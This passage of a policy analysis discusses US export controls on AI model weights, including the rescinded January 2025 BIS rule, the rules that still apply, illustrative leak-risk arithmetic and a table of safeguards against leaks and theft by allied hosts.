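No historical case shows how often model weights held by an ally would leak. Fuchs took secrets from an American laboratory rather than an ally's, smuggled chips had to pass through brokers and customs, and SK Telecom held no model weights. Even with closer cases, calculating a rate would require knowing how many allied holders kept similar secrets and for how many years, which nobody has counted.

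Estimating the risk of a leak from experience with weights would take a long time. Ten holder-years (one holder keeping weights for one year is one holder-year) without a leak would still be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a yearly risk as high as 26 percent per holder. Ruling out a risk above 2 percent would take nearly 150 leak-free holder-years, and a single undetected theft would make that record false.

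### The January 2025 control on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any foreign country. It used training computation as a rough measure of a model's ability and set the threshold at 10^26 operations. For a simple model, the rule estimates six operations per weight for each token of training data. A model with a trillion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and sending its weights abroad would require a licence.

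The control also covered models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to US export rules. Most advanced chips are subject to those rules, so the control would have given the US government a say over models that allies had developed themselves.

BIS left out several kinds of sharing:

- Developers could still publish weights for anyone to download.
- Closed models no more capable than the best published one needed no licence, because a rival would have no reason to divert them. The control would therefore have released older models as open ones caught up.
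- The rule placed no new restrictions on remote access to a model through an app or a programming interface.

A company based in the United States or in one of the 18 partners could receive controlled weights without a licence. The 18 included Britain, Japan and South Korea but not Israel, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates. The company could store the weights anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, if the storage site met BIS's security conditions. Microsoft could therefore have stored a model in Abu Dhabi without a licence if the site qualified, whereas G42 would have needed a licence, and BIS would normally have refused it.

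A list of trusted countries cannot deal with doubts about a single company. SK Telecom is based in South Korea, one of the 18 trusted countries under the 2025 rule, so it could in principle have received the full weights of an advanced American model without a licence. In June 2026 the White House did not want it to have even remote access to Mythos.

Under one of the security conditions, the host had to vet everyone who could enter the data centre without an escort. It had to exclude people under US sanctions and anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of an embargoed country. People who had worked for companies based in such a country needed closer checks. The host also needed a programme to detect insiders who might steal or misuse what they had access to.

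These checks would probably have kept out a former Chinese official, but Fuchs had no Soviet employer on his record. The programme to detect insiders would have been more likely to catch someone like him, although security at wartime Los Alamos missed him.

This rule let permanent employees of American and partner-country companies work with the weights without a separate licence, whatever their nationality. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic was much stricter, since it covered the company's own foreign staff.

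### The end of the control and what still applies

The control on weights had no practical effect. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule, and until January 2026 to meet the security conditions for storage. Two days before the first deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and Kessler told its officers not to, according to Mondaq (2025). There is therefore no evidence from this rule about whether the security conditions would have protected weights abroad.

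BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that this removed the control on weights, the related rule for models trained abroad, and the exception for partner countries. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the rescission mostly formalized the existing position because BIS had never enforced the rule.

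Hoefer notes that the Commerce Department's export rules have long covered software and electronic transfers of unpublished technical data. Unpublished American weights probably still come under those rules, but without a specific control, a developer needs no licence to send them to most countries.

An ally would probably still need an export license to pass the weights to a blacklisted company such as Huawei. It might not need one for a Chinese company that isn't blacklisted and has no known military connection. This is a large gap if the purpose is to prevent diversion, although a developer could forbid the transfer in its contract.

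Some restrictions depend on what the recipient will do. The catch-all rules require a licence when a supplier knows that an item will help make weapons of mass destruction or support military intelligence in certain countries. In May 2025 BIS said these rules could apply when someone supplies chips to train a model for a Chinese company, or when American citizens or companies support the training. The rules are hard to apply to an ally that says it knows nothing about the buyer's plans.

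BIS can also tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence, as it did with Anthropic. WilmerHale reports that the November rule adds another power to send such letters, to deal with data centres that might serve forbidden customers. A letter can quickly stop a planned transfer if officials hear of it, but it can't retrieve a file that has already been sent. If the US government supplied a model to an ally as a military item under the arms law, the ally would have to promise not to retransfer it, as it would with a missile.

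A new control on weights might also face a court challenge. Vagle writes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. The free-speech argument seems stronger for a developer who wants to publish a model than for one who wants to give a secret copy to a foreign ministry.

### Safeguards for a host and for a thief

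A licensed host has agreed to conditions and has something to lose by breaking them. Because no such agreement binds a thief, most protection against theft has to work before the model weights are taken.

| Safeguard | Effect on a licensed host | Effect on a thief trying to get the file | Effect once the thief has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract or retransfer promise | Penalties for passing the file on | None | None |
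| Staff vetting | Keeps out some people who might leak it | Makes it harder to place a spy | None |
| Developer runs the machines | Host has no copy of its own | Leaves fewer people to recruit | None |
| Limit on outgoing data | Works if the host can't change it | Slows theft over a network | None |
| Different marks in each copy | Can identify the host that leaked | May deter an insider who fears being traced | Can show where the file came from |
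| Threat to withhold chips, aid or intelligence | Strong reason for a government to protect the file | Deters an ally that expects Washington to find out | May deter it from selling the file |
| Chip controls on the rival | Reduce the harm from a leak | Make the file less attractive | Limit large-scale use |

The best protection against a dishonest host is to leave the developer in charge of the machines. But the developer, or Washington through the developer, could then switch off the model during a dispute. A government that remembers how American pressure ended the Phalcon sale might not accept that dependence for a model its armed forces relied on.

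Refusing to license a copy also has a risk, because an ally that can't get the model legally has more reason to steal it. With invented numbers again, suppose a licensed copy has a 0.5 percent chance per year of reaching a rival, while a stolen copy has a 3 percent chance because nobody outside can check its security. If there is a 10 percent chance that the ally will steal the model when refused, the yearly risk from refusing is 0.3 percent, which is lower than the risk from licensing. If the chance of theft is 20 percent, the risk from refusing rises to 0.6 percent, and licensing is slightly safer. Most allies probably lack the skill to steal a well-protected model or would not risk being caught, in which case refusing is safer, though it also denies them the model's benefits.

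A developer could reduce the harm from either choice by keeping its newest model at home and licensing the previous one. BIS saw a similar benefit in spreading weights gradually, which gives developers time to learn what each generation can do and prepare safeguards before copies go abroad. The ally would have a weaker model for some months, but a leak would give a rival less, and the ally would have less reason to steal than if it had received nothing.
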